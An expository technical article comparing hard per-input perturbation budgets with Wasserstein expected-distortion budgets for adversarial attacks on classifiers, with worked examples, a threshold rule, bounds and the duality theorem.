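# Hard perturbation budgets and expected-distortion constraints for adversaries in machine learning

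## The two constraints defined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too faint for a person to see. Anyone measuring how well a model withstands such attacks must first decide how much the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model would be marked wrong for correctly answering "dog".

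Most research limits how far the attacker can move each input, so that no picture ends up further than a fixed distance ε from its original. A smaller body of work limits only the average movement over all inputs, so the attacker can leave some pictures alone and change others a lot. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls these pointwise and distributional threat models, while *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms norm-bounded perturbations and distribution shift. Below, "hard budget" means the limit on each input and "expected budget" means the limit on the average. Outside image recognition, *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) defines both kinds of attack for neural networks that choose trades to offset financial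 risk.

### The classifier, the loss and the distance

Let x be an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and let y be its correct label. A classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. A loss ℓ(x, y) measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest is the error loss, which equals 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of inputs misclassified. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) count a tie for the highest score as a mistake. Training usually uses smoother losses such as cross-entropy, which also rise when the model has little confidence in a correct answer. The definitions below apply to both kinds of loss.

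Inputs and labels come from a reference distribution P, which in an experiment is normally the test set with equal weight on each of its N inputs. The adversary knows the model and replaces each input x with an altered input x′. The size of the change is measured by a norm, ‖x′ − x‖. The two common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Le and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a hard budget of that size lets each value change by up to about 3% of that range.

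The adversary may not touch the labels. Otherwise it could relabel a correctly classified cat as a dog and claim an error without altering the picture. Bai, Mehrabi and Le with their respective colleagues all build this rule into the distance itself:

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′.

Changing even a tiny share of the labels then makes the distance infinite, so no finite budget allows it. Mehrabi and colleagues say that they chose this distance for simplicity and that their results extend to distances that also let the adversary alter y.

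The distance to error of an input is the smallest distance the adversary must move it to make the model misclassify it. This distance is zero if the model already misclassifies the input.

### The limits as rules about moving inputs

Under the hard budget, every altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input. The adversary searches separately for each input, looking for the point within ε of it with the highest loss. The damage is the average of these losses. For the error loss, this average is the robust error, which equals the share of inputs whose distance to error is at most ε.

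Under the expected budget of order p, where p is a number from 1 upwards, the rule covers all the inputs jointly:

(1/N) × [ d(x₁, x₁′)ᵖ + d(x₂, x₂′)ᵖ + … + d(x_N, x_N′)ᵖ ] ≤ εᵖ.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) describes the attack as a joint perturbation of all points subject to a budget on the total deviation. The constraint limits the average distance when p = 1 (the mean budget) and the average squared distance when p = 2 (the root-mean-square budget). Because of the squaring, a move of length 2 uses up four times as much of the root-mean-square budget as a move of length 1.

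The letter p can be confusing because researchers who study adversarial examples also use it in "ℓp attacks", where it describes how to add up changes across the pixels of one image. Bai and colleagues write r for the exponent across pixels and p for the exponent across images. The same attack can use r = ∞, which measures each image's change by its largest pixel change, and p = 2, which averages the squares of those changes over the test set.

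For example, suppose that the model correctly classifies four inputs, A, B, C and D, whose distances to error are 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and that ε = 1.

Under the hard budget, the adversary can cause errors on A and B, because 0.5 and 0.8 are below the budget of 1. It cannot cause errors on C or D, no matter how little it uses on the others, so the robust error is 50%.

The mean budget requires the four distances to sum to no more than 4. Since 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.5 is exactly 4, the adversary can turn all four inputs into errors and the robust error is 100%.

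The root-mean-square budget requires the four squared distances, 0.25, 0.64, 1.44 and 2.25, to sum to no more than 4. The adversary causes the most errors by starting with the smallest. Moving A, B and C uses 2.33 of the budget and leaves 1.67, which is less than the 2.25 needed for D. An adversary who must move each input whole therefore stops at three errors. An adversary who can split inputs could use the remaining 1.67 to move about 74% of D's probability mass, reaching a robust error of (3 + 0.742)/4, or about 93.6%.

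Moving 74% of an input means moving 74% of the probability assigned to it. D makes up a quarter of the reference distribution, and the adversary alters it in 74% of the cases in which it comes up. To state a rule that permits this, we need a way to record where each share of probability goes.

### The same limits through couplings

Such a record is a coupling of two distributions P and Q, meaning a joint distribution over pairs (original, altered) in which the originals alone follow P and the altered inputs alone follow Q. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares P and Q to two piles of sand and the coupling to a transport plan for reshaping one pile into the other by carrying sand from each origin to various destinations. The plan for the root-mean-square attack on the four inputs is shown below.

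| Input | Share moved into error | Distance moved | Share left in place | Cost (share × distance²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| C | 0.250 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| D | 0.186 | 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.4175 |
| Total | 0.936 | | 0.064 | 1.0000 |

The total cost is the average squared distance, and it comes to ε² = 1.

Many plans can turn P into the same Q, and some are wasteful. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the price of the cheapest, after taking a p-th root so that the result is again a distance:

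Wₚ(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all couplings of P and Q, of (average of d(original, altered)ᵖ)^(1/p).

An expected-budget adversary of order p may therefore choose any distribution Q with Wₚ(P, Q) ≤ ε, and the damage is the largest average loss that any such Q produces. Researchers call the set of permitted Q a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P. This formulation doesn't record which input moved where. If the adversary swapped two cat pictures, Q would equal P and the distance would be zero. Leaving out this information doesn't change the damage, because the average loss depends only on the inputs the model receives.

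Splitting inputs between destinations matters little when the test set is large. Le and colleagues fix a finite list of candidate destinations for each input and solve for the best shares. This is a linear program with one equation for each of the N inputs and one constraint for the budget, and it has an optimal solution with at most N + 1 nonzero shares. Each input needs at least one, so at most one input is split between two destinations. Forbidding that split therefore lowers the error rate by at most 1/N. In the four-input example, the error rate falls from 93.6% to 75%, but on a test set of 10,000 images it would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. Staib and Jegelka have a similar bound for losses that change at a rate of at most L as the input moves. For these losses, forbidding splits reduces the loss the adversary can cause by at most L × D/N, where D is the furthest a single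 point can move.

As p rises, the average of the p-th powers depends more and more on the largest moves. At p = ∞ only the largest one counts, and W∞(P, Q) is the smallest possible maximum movement over all couplings (strictly, the essential supremum, a maximum that ignores moves of probability zero). A distribution Q satisfies W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε when the adversary can produce it by moving every input by at most ε, so this constraint is the hard budget. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives the same informal reading. Mehrabi and colleagues note that the correspondence follows immediately from the definitions.

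### Why the expected budget does at least as much damage

Staib and Jegelka gave a short proof that, for any fixed model and any p, an expected-budget adversary does at least as much damage as a hard-budget adversary with the same ε, and exactly as much when p = ∞. They then based a training method on this result.

For each input x with label y, the hard-budget adversary picks the altered input T(x, y) that maximises the loss within distance ε of x. Applying T to every input turns the data distribution P into a new distribution, Q*. The average loss under Q* is therefore the model's average loss against the hard-budget adversary.

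The expected-budget adversary can also choose Q*. Pairing each x with T(x, y) gives a coupling of P and Q* in which no distance exceeds ε, so the average p-th power of the distance is at most εᵖ. Wₚ(P, Q*) is the p-th root of the smallest such average over all couplings, so Wₚ(P, Q*) ≤ ε. The expected-budget adversary can therefore copy the hard-budget attack, and it will choose a stronger one if one is available.

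For p = ∞, the argument also works in reverse. If W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, some coupling of P and Q moves no input farther than ε. The loss at each altered input is therefore at most the worst loss within ε of the original input, and averaging over the inputs shows that the expected loss under Q cannot exceed the hard-budget damage. Splitting an input's probability among several points does not help the adversary here either, because putting all of it on the worst point within ε does at least as much damage.

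The backward step assumes that a worst point exists and that the choices for different inputs together form a proper distribution. On continuous distributions, both assumptions need to be checked. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a second proof of the equality for losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values (the error loss takes two). *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which the per-input definition, the definition through maps like T and the definition through W∞ agree. For a finite test set, this is hardly a difficulty because the adversary makes only N choices.

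The same reasoning ranks the expected budgets among themselves. Suppose p < q, and suppose a coupling satisfies the budget of order q, so that the average of d^q is at most ε^q. Raising a non-negative number to the power q/p is a convex operation, and Jensen's inequality therefore gives

(average of dᵖ)^(q/p) ≤ average of d^q ≤ ε^q.

Taking the appropriate root of both ends shows that the average of dᵖ is at most εᵖ, which is the budget of order p. Every attack allowed at order q is therefore also allowed at order p, so the set of allowed attacks never grows as p rises. For example, with ε = 1, moves of 0, 0, 0 and 4 satisfy the mean budget but violate the root-mean-square budget, because their mean square is 4.

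The next table shows the four inputs for several values of the order p, again with ε = 1. The middle column gives the farthest the adversary can move one whole input if it uses its whole budget on that input, which is 4^(1/p). If it split the input, it could move a smaller share farther.

| Order p | Longest move of one whole input | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean budget) | 4.00 | 100% |
| 2 (root-mean-square budget) | 2.00 | 93.6% |
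| 4 | 1.41 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 65.7% |
| 20 | 1.07 | 52.6% |
| ∞ (hard budget) | 1.00 | 50% |

Bai and colleagues call the distributional threat model strictly stronger for every finite p. It does allow the adversary more perturbations, but both adversaries do equal damage if the classifier already misclassifies every input or if every input lies within ε of an error.

Staib and Jegelka explain the extra damage by the intuition that some examples are easier to disturb than others. Bai and colleagues similarly say that the attacker can make smaller changes to images close to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction changes, and larger changes to those farther away. Among the four inputs, the adversary under the hard budget needs distances of only 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, a total of 1.3 out of the 4 units that an average of 1 would permit. The remaining 2.7 units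 are useless to it because it may not transfer them to C and D.

Differences between inputs explain only part of the gap. Suppose all four inputs had a distance to error of 1.25. A hard budget of 1 would produce no errors, while a mean budget of 1 would be enough to cause errors on 4/1.25 = 3.2 of the four, a robust error of 80%. These inputs are equally hard to disturb, so the gap here comes from the adversary's freedom to leave some inputs alone and concentrate its budget on the others. In general, the size of the gap depends on the full set of distances to error.

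### What the expected budget is not

Some attacks with "Wasserstein" in their names use a different idea. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) treat the brightness of a single image's pixels as the mass to be moved. The distance between an image and its altered copy depends on how much brightness must move between pixels and how far. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, although it can alter many pixel values drastically. Their attack cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3% with a radius of 0.1, which corresponds to moving 10% of an image's mass by one pixel.

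This is a hard budget because each image has its own ball of radius 0.1, and any distance left unused on one image cannot be transferred to another. The Wasserstein distance replaces the norm ‖x′ − x‖. Wong and colleagues contrast their attack, which uses the Wasserstein distance to perturb each example, with work by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi that uses it to perturb the underlying data distribution. A researcher could combine the two by limiting the expected per-image Wasserstein distance.

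*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the original per-image Wasserstein distance, which compares images only after rescaling each to the same total brightness. Dividing the pixel values of handwritten digits by 30 therefore leaves them at distance zero from the originals, yet it caused a model trained to resist the attack to misclassify 86% of the test set. The paper's corrected definition requires the altered image to keep its total brightness.

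Random noise of a given average size also differs from an expected budget, even though both are described by an average distance. Whoever adds noise fixes its distribution without looking at the model, whereas the adversary chooses perturbations after seeing the model, as Mehrabi and colleagues stress. Bai and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Noise whose average p-th power of length is at most εᵖ produces a distribution inside the Wasserstein ball, so the error rate under such noise can never exceed the robust error and can be much lower.

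Suppose we add noise of Euclidean length 1 to input A in a random direction. The nearest error is only 0.5 away, so an adversary could reach it with a perturbation half as long as the noise. But if the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and the decision boundary is flat, the component of the noise towards the boundary is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The boundary is about 28 times as far away as that, so the noise will almost never cross it. High accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand either kind of adversary.

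The average smallest perturbation is the easiest of these to mistake for an expected budget, because the arithmetic looks the same. Le and colleagues list several attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model, including DeepFool from 2016 and the Carlini–Wagner attacks from 2017. Papers on such attacks have often reported the average size of the changes they found over the test set. Hu and colleagues also report that, on a standard digit classifier, the mean radius needed to break the entire test set was 0.443 with the attack of Wong and colleagues and 0.135 with their own. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the drop reflects a better search, and the true average may be lower still.

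Such an average is a result of the attack, whereas an expected budget is a limit set in advance. If the attack finds each input's true distance to error, the average of those distances is the smallest mean budget that lets an adversary turn every input into an error. For A, B, C and D that average is 1, so the mean budget with ε = 1 was exactly enough to produce four errors.

At any other budget, the average distance to error does little to determine the robust error, which depends on how the distances are spread over the inputs. Four inputs that each have a distance to error of exactly 1 have the same average as A to D. A hard budget of 0.9 yields a robust error of 50% on A to D and 0% on the other four, while a mean budget of 0.9 yields 93.3% and 90%. Bai and colleagues similarly criticize research that reports the maximum distortion a network can withstand, because they see no immediate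 connection between that figure and accuracy under attack, especially under a distributional attack.

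## How many more errors an expected budget allows

When the loss only counts errors, each input the adversary pushes across the decision boundary adds 1/N to the loss on a test set of N inputs. The budget this uses depends on the input's distance to error, m. Moving the input by exactly m turns it into an error and uses mᵖ/N of the total budget εᵖ. Knowing m for every input is therefore enough to compute the best expected-budget attack exactly.

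### Why the cheapest inputs go first

An adversary wastes budget if it moves an input that the model already gets wrong, moves an input only part of the way to an error, or moves it past the nearest error. The adversary therefore only has to choose which inputs to turn into errors.

Suppose an attack causes an error on an input at distance 0.6 and leaves another at distance 0.2 unchanged. Attacking the closer input instead produces the same number of errors and uses less of the budget. The same swap improves any attack that skips a closer input for a farther one, or at least makes it no worse, so a best attack changes inputs in increasing order of m until the budget runs out.

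Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify this as a fractional knapsack problem. In a knapsack problem, someone packs the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity, and in the fractional version they may cut items into pieces. Let vᵢ be the share of probability that the adversary moves from input i into error. It then solves:

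maximise v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N,

subject to 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/N for every i, and m₁ᵖv₁ + m₂ᵖv₂ + … + m_Nᵖv_N ≤ εᵖ.

Inputs that the model already misclassifies have m = 0 and count as errors without using any of the budget, so the robust error starts from the model's ordinary error rate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the problem for a general transport cost. Setting that cost to the p-th power of the distance gives the budget of order p.

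On a test set with equal weights, moving the inputs with the smallest distances first is also optimal for an adversary who must move inputs whole, because each input adds the same amount to the error. With unequal weights, this rule can do much worse than the optimum. Suppose a reference distribution puts 10% of its probability on an input at distance 0.5 and 90% on an input at distance 1, and the mean budget is 0.9. Turning the first input into an error uses 0.05 of the budget, and turning the second uses 0.9. An adversary who must move inputs whole and starts with the first has 0.85 left, which is too little for the second, so the error is 10%. Skipping the first input would have allowed an error of 90%. The rule doesn't have this problem if the adversary can split an input's probability, because it can then turn the first input, use the remaining 0.85 on part of the second and reach an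 error of 95%.

Researchers in operations research found the same attack while studying decisions that must stay safe with high probability even when the assumed distribution of the data is somewhat wrong. In their work, "unsafe" takes the place of "misclassified". *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) gives a test that needs only sorting and adding. To check whether a mean budget of ε can push the error above 20% on 10,000 inputs, the test adds up the 2,000 smallest distances to error and divides the sum by 10,000. If the result is at least ε, the error stays at or below 20%. In the worst case that *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes, the closest safe points move, at most one point is split, and points that are already unsafe or too far from the unsafe set stay where they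 are.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright extend the test to any distribution, continuous or finite. To reach an error rate of ρ, the adversary needs a mean budget of ρ times the average distance to error among the share ρ of inputs closest to error. In finance this average is called the conditional value-at-risk, and it measures the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Each additional percentage point of error requires at least as much budget as the one before. The average distance over all inputs also gives a lower bound on the error rate the adversary can achieve. With a mean budget of ε, an adversary that moves the same fraction of every input's probability turns a share ε/(average m) into errors, or all of them if the ratio exceeds 1. Moving the inputs closest to error first produces at least as many errors.

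### The threshold rule

Since the adversary works outwards from the cheapest inputs, a single number describes its attack: the distance t at which the budget runs out. Every input with m ≤ t becomes an error and the others stay correct. The value of t comes from the condition that the attack uses the whole budget:

(1/N) × [sum of mᵖ over the inputs with m ≤ t] = εᵖ.

The sum is divided by the total number of inputs, including those the adversary leaves unchanged. If the sum over all N inputs, divided by N, is less than εᵖ, the budget allows an error on every input and the robust error is 100%.

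Let H(t) be the robust error under a hard budget of radius t, which is the share of inputs with m ≤ t. The robust error under an expected budget of size ε is H evaluated at the threshold, so the attack causes the same errors as a hard-budget attack with that threshold as its radius. The threshold is at least ε, because turning each input within ε of an error uses at most εᵖ/N of the budget, and turning all of them cannot exceed it.

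Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove the rule in a much more general setting, with applications such as the probability that an insurer is ruined. They show that the worst-case probability of an event equals the ordinary probability of an enlarged event that includes everything close enough to the original. Their derivation replaces the limit with a penalty. Suppose the adversary gains 1 for each error and loses γ for each unit of distance to the power p. Turning an input is then worthwhile when γmᵖ is at most 1, which means m is at most (1/γ)^(1/p). Raising γ lowers this cut-off, and when γ is high enough that the average p-th power of the distance moved falls to εᵖ, the cut-off is the threshold t.

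The condition for t has no exact solution if many inputs share the distance at which the budget runs out, because the budget then covers only some of them. Blanchet and Murthy handle this by randomizing. The adversary causes errors on all the nearer inputs, then on each tied input with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by the budget needed for the whole tied group. The robust error then lies between the value of H just below t and its value at t.

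With or without ties, the curve of H against radius is enough to calculate the robust error under any expected budget. Two models with the same curve are therefore equally vulnerable to every adversary with such a budget, even if they misclassify different images for different reasons. For any radius t, the mean budget needed to cause an error on every input that lies within t of one equals the area between the curve and a horizontal line drawn from the vertical axis to the curve at height H(t).

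In practice the curve is only an estimate. An attack on a real network finds some misclassified point near each input, but a nearer one may exist, so the distance it reports is either exact or too large. Overestimated distances make the inputs appear to use more of the budget, so the knapsack gives a robust error that is too low. Using proven lower bounds on the distances instead gives an upper bound on the error.

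### Two cases with the same budget

If ε = 0.08 and the distances from inputs to their nearest errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hard-budget adversary causes errors on the 8% of inputs that lie within 0.08 of an error.

Under the mean budget, the adversary causes an error on every input whose distance is at most a threshold t. These inputs make up a share t of the test set and their average distance is t/2, so the mean perturbation over the whole test set is t²/2. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives t = 0.4 and a robust error of 40%. Under the root-mean-square budget, the average squared distance of these inputs is t²/3, so the mean squared perturbation over the whole test set is t³/3. Setting this equal to 0.08² = 0.0064 gives t ≈ 0.268 and a robust error of 26.8%.

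Suppose that every input has a distance to error of exactly 0.1. A hard budget of 0.08 allows no errors. A mean budget of 0.08 allows errors on 80% of the inputs, because causing errors on all of them would require a mean distance of 0.1. A root-mean-square budget of 0.08 limits the mean squared distance to 0.0064. Causing errors on every input would require 0.01, so this budget allows errors on 64% of them.

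| Order p | Distances evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Every distance equal to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean budget) | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 (root-mean-square budget) | 26.8% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| ∞ (hard budget) | 8.0% | 0% |

In the evenly spread case, the adversary leaves most of the hard budget unused. It changes the classification of 8% of inputs by moving them an average of only 0.04. Averaged over the whole test set, this is 0.0032 per input, or 4% of what a mean budget of 0.08 permits.

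The equal-distance case has the larger gap even though its inputs do not differ in distance, as with the four inputs at distance 1.25 earlier. But the two cases also have different average distances, 0.5 and 0.1, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of variation between inputs. A better comparison keeps the average at 0.1 and spreads the distances evenly from 0 to 0.2. With ε = 0.08, the error rate is then 40% under the hard budget, 78.3% under the root-mean-square budget and 89.4% under the mean budget. The variation helps all three adversaries, but it helps the hard-budget adversary most, so the gap between the hard and mean budgets shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 49.

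The result reverses when ε is larger than the common distance. At ε = 0.12, every adversary can cause errors on all the inputs if they are all at distance 0.1, so there is no gap. If the distances are instead spread from 0 to 0.2, the hard-budget adversary misses the 40% of inputs that lie beyond 0.12, while the mean-budget adversary causes errors on all of them because the average distance is 0.1. This gap is entirely due to differences between inputs, since the mean-budget adversary uses less than ε on close inputs and can use more on distant ones. When ε is too small to reach typical inputs, an expected budget helps mainly because the adversary can leave some inputs unchanged and perturb others by more than ε.

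### What happens as the budget shrinks

Many applications concern small changes, so it matters how quickly the error grows from ε = 0. Let f be the density near zero of the inputs' distances to error, so a small interval of width w there contains a share fw of the inputs. We leave aside inputs that the model already misclassifies, because they add the same amount to the error under every budget.

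A hard budget then adds errors on about fε of the inputs. Under the mean budget, the turned inputs make up a share ft and have an average distance of t/2, so the threshold satisfies ft²/2 = ε. This gives t = √(2ε/f), and the added error is

f × √(2ε/f) = √(2fε).

The same calculation for a general order p gives (p + 1)^(1/(p+1)) × (fε)^(p/(p+1)). For the root-mean-square budget (p = 2), this is about 1.44 × (fε)^(2/3). As p grows, the general expression approaches the hard-budget value fε.

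The square root of a small ε is much larger than ε, so a budget that looks negligible as a limit on each input can still cause noticeable error as a limit on the average. In the evenly spread case, f = 1, and reducing ε from 0.08 to 0.0008 cuts the hard-budget error by a factor of 100, from 8% to 0.08%, but cuts the mean-budget error only by a factor of 10, from 40% to 4%. The gap between the two errors shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of mean-budget to hard-budget error rises from 5 to 50.

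Le and colleagues credit Yang and Gao with relating the Wasserstein radius's effect on this loss to the data density near the decision boundary. Their own measurements suggest that a constant density can be a good approximation well beyond very small budgets. One CIFAR-10 network had 84.6% accuracy without an attack and 58.5% under their attack with a hard budget. From these two numbers alone, the formulas predict 25.8% accuracy for the root-mean-square budget and 12.4% for the mean budget. The measured accuracies under the same attack were 25.2% and 12.9%. For their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet examples, the formulas predict 0% accuracy, slightly below the measured 1% to 4%.

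The square root depends on the density of inputs being positive at the boundary. If the density instead falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the error grows like ε² under a hard budget and like ε^(2/3) under a mean budget. When ε is small enough, both adversaries cause fewer errors than before, but the ratio of mean-budget error to hard-budget error increases faster as ε shrinks.

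On a finite test set, the correctly classified input closest to an error is some distance η > 0 away from it. A hard budget below η adds no errors. Under a mean budget of ε, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the robust error is exactly the ordinary error plus ε/η, as long as the budget is too small to turn one whole input into an error. This linear growth ends very early for any sizeable test set. With 10,000 inputs at evenly spaced distances of 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on up to 1, it ends at ε = 0.00000001, and once the budget covers more than a handful of inputs, the robust error grows nearly in proportion to the square root of the budget.

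### A bound from one hard-budget result

The threshold rule uses the whole curve H up to t. A researcher who knows the hard-budget error at only one or two radii can still compute an upper bound on the error under an expected budget.

Choose any radius t above zero. An input can end up misclassified in only two ways: either it started within t of an error, or the adversary moved it further than t. The first group is a share H(t) of the inputs. The second can be at most a share (ε/t)ᵖ, because if more inputs than that had moved further than t, their moves alone would have pushed the average of the p-th powers above εᵖ. This step is Markov's inequality, a standard limit on how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Adding the two shares gives

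robust error under the expected budget ≤ H(t) + (ε/t)ᵖ.

For example, suppose a model's error under a hard budget of radius t = 0.32 is at most 30%, and ε = 0.08. Then ε/t is 1/4, so the error is at most 30% + 25% = 55% under a mean budget and at most 30% + 6.25% = 36.25% under a root-mean-square budget. The bound is more useful at higher orders, where large moves use more of the budget.

How far the bound exceeds the exact error rate depends on the distances. If every distance is 0.1, H(t) is zero for any t below 0.1, so as t approaches 0.1 the bound approaches the exact values of 80% for the mean budget and 64% for the root-mean-square budget. In the evenly spread case, the best choice of t gives bounds of 56.6% for the mean budget and 35.1% for the root-mean-square budget, while the exact values are 40% and 26.8%.

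The loss arises because the bound counts every input within t of an error as free. The price argument of Blanchet and Murthy corrects this by giving each such input only partial credit:

robust error under the expected budget ≤ (ε/t)ᵖ + average of max(0, 1 − (m/t)ᵖ).

When p = 1, an input at distance m = t/2 now contributes 1/2 to the average, whereas the simpler bound would have counted it as 1. The new formula holds because any misclassified input must have moved at least m, so its shares of the two terms add up to at least 1. The formula is exact at the true threshold. In the evenly spread case with p = 1 and t = 0.4, both terms are 0.2, and they add up to the correct 40%. However, the formula requires the distances of all inputs within t, which the simpler bound does not need.

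### Comparing the adversaries at the same ε

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, describe the expected-budget adversary as more powerful than a hard-budget adversary with the same budget. One can object that the first budget limits the average perturbation, while the second limits every perturbation. An adversary limited to an average of 0.08 may move some inputs by 0.4, as in the evenly spread case, so it unsurprisingly does more damage than one that may never exceed 0.08.

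The objection that equal values of ε make for an unfair comparison is partly right, but it depends on how far the hard-budget adversary moves each input. An attack that maximises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy can keep increasing the loss after an input is misclassified, so it may move every input by the full ε. Its average and root-mean-square movements are then both ε. An expected-budget adversary with the same ε uses no more total movement than this attack, and its only advantage is that it distributes the movement better across inputs.

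A hard-budget adversary could move only the inputs it can turn into errors, and move each only as far as needed. Its average distortion would then be the sum in the threshold rule, with t set to the hard radius. On the evenly spread distances, this attack with a hard budget of 0.08 has an average movement of 0.0032, as calculated above. An expected-budget adversary allowed the same average has a threshold satisfying t²/2 = 0.0032, so t = 0.08 and it turns the same 8% of inputs into errors. For every order and every set of distances, this hard-budget attack is the same as the best expected-budget attack with equal average distortion, so the two cause equally many errors.

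Hard and mean budgets can also be matched by the damage they do. On the evenly spread distances, a hard budget of 0.08 does as much damage as a mean budget of 0.0032 or a root-mean-square budget of about 0.013, while a mean budget of 0.08 does as much as a hard budget of 0.4. The hard budget is 25 times the mean budget in the first case and 5 times in the second, so no fixed conversion factor, such as ten, works even for a single model. When every distance is 0.1, some budgets have no equivalent. A hard budget then produces an error of either 0% or 100%, so no radius reproduces the 80% error of a mean budget of 0.08.

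The exchange rate depends on the model because the threshold does. Someone who wants to specify an attacker before training or choosing a model therefore cannot set ε by matching damage, since the matching ε would change with each candidate model. Using the same ε for both attackers at least fixes the rule in advance. That comparison measures how much an attacker gains from being able to shift a given allowance between inputs, not the relative strength of two attackers with comparable resources.

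The number of errors also depends on whether the adversary can pool its budget across the whole test set, within each class, or not at all. Pydi and Jog give their expected-budget adversary a separate budget of ε for each label, so it cannot perturb cats less in order to perturb dogs more. Suppose half the inputs are cats at distance 0.1 from an error, half are dogs at distance 0.4, and ε is 0.05. With one mean budget for the whole test set, the adversary can cause an error on every cat, for a robust error of 50%. With a separate mean budget for each class, it can cause errors on half the cats and an eighth of the dogs, or 31.25% of all inputs. With a hard budget, it can cause none.

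The two constraints can rank two models differently, however ε is rescaled. Suppose the first model has 10% of its inputs at distance 0.01 from an error and 90% at distance 0.09, and the second has 20% at distance 0.07 and 80% at distance 1. Under a hard budget of 0.08, the first model has the lower error, 10% against 20%. Under a mean budget of 0.01, the first has an error of 20% and the second about 14%, and under a mean budget of 0.08, about 98% and 27%. The second model is at least as good at every mean budget, because causing errors on any given share of its inputs requires at least as large a mean perturbation as for the same share of the first model's. The same is true of the root-mean-square budget. The error under a hard budget of 0.08 does not reflect that most of the first model's inputs lie just out of reach, and no mean or root-mean-square budget reproduces its ranking. Budgets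 of higher order can, because they give more weight to the longer moves that the first model requires. At order 4, for example, a budget of 0.047 produces errors on about 17% of the first model's inputs and 20% of the second's.

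## How much more loss an expected budget allows

The threshold rule works only for the error loss. Training losses such as cross-entropy and squared error can rise with even a small move, keep rising after the model gets an input wrong, and have no upper limit. For these losses, the distances to error do not determine the best attack.

### Replacing the budget with a price

Let V(ε) be the highest average loss that an adversary can cause with an expected budget of order p, so that V(0) is the average loss without an attack. The duality theorem replaces the search over all permitted distributions with a search for one number, γ:

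V(ε) = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γεᵖ + average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ of ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖ᵖ ] }.

The square bracket describes an adversary who faces a penalty instead of a budget. The penalty is γ times the distance to the power p. For each input, this adversary picks the altered version with the highest loss minus penalty. The average is over the original data, so the formula contains no altered distribution. The term γεᵖ is the penalty for using the whole budget.

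Half of the theorem has a short proof. For any permitted attack and any γ ≥ 0, let the penalty at each altered input be γ times the p-th power of the distance moved. The loss minus the penalty is at most the maximum in the square bracket. The average penalty is at most γεᵖ, because the average of the p-th powers of the distances is at most εᵖ. Averaging the first bound over the inputs and adding the second shows that the attack's average loss is at most the expression in curly brackets.

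It is harder to prove that some γ makes this bound exact. Blanchet and Murthy prove this for any loss that has a finite average and takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The error loss meets these conditions if ties for the highest score count as mistakes. Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a very similar theorem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), posted a few days later. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi applied the result to neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), where the adversary can't change labels.

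A shared budget forces the adversary to plan all the moves together. If distortion is instead penalized at a rate γ, the penalty for moving one image doesn't depend on what happens to the rest. An attack on 10,000 images then becomes 10,000 separate searches, repeated for different values of γ.

Blanchet and Murthy also describe the optimal attack, if one exists. It moves each input only to a point that maximises that input's penalised loss at the best γ. If γ is above zero, the attack uses the entire budget. If γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move every input to where its loss is highest, so a larger budget would not increase the expected loss.

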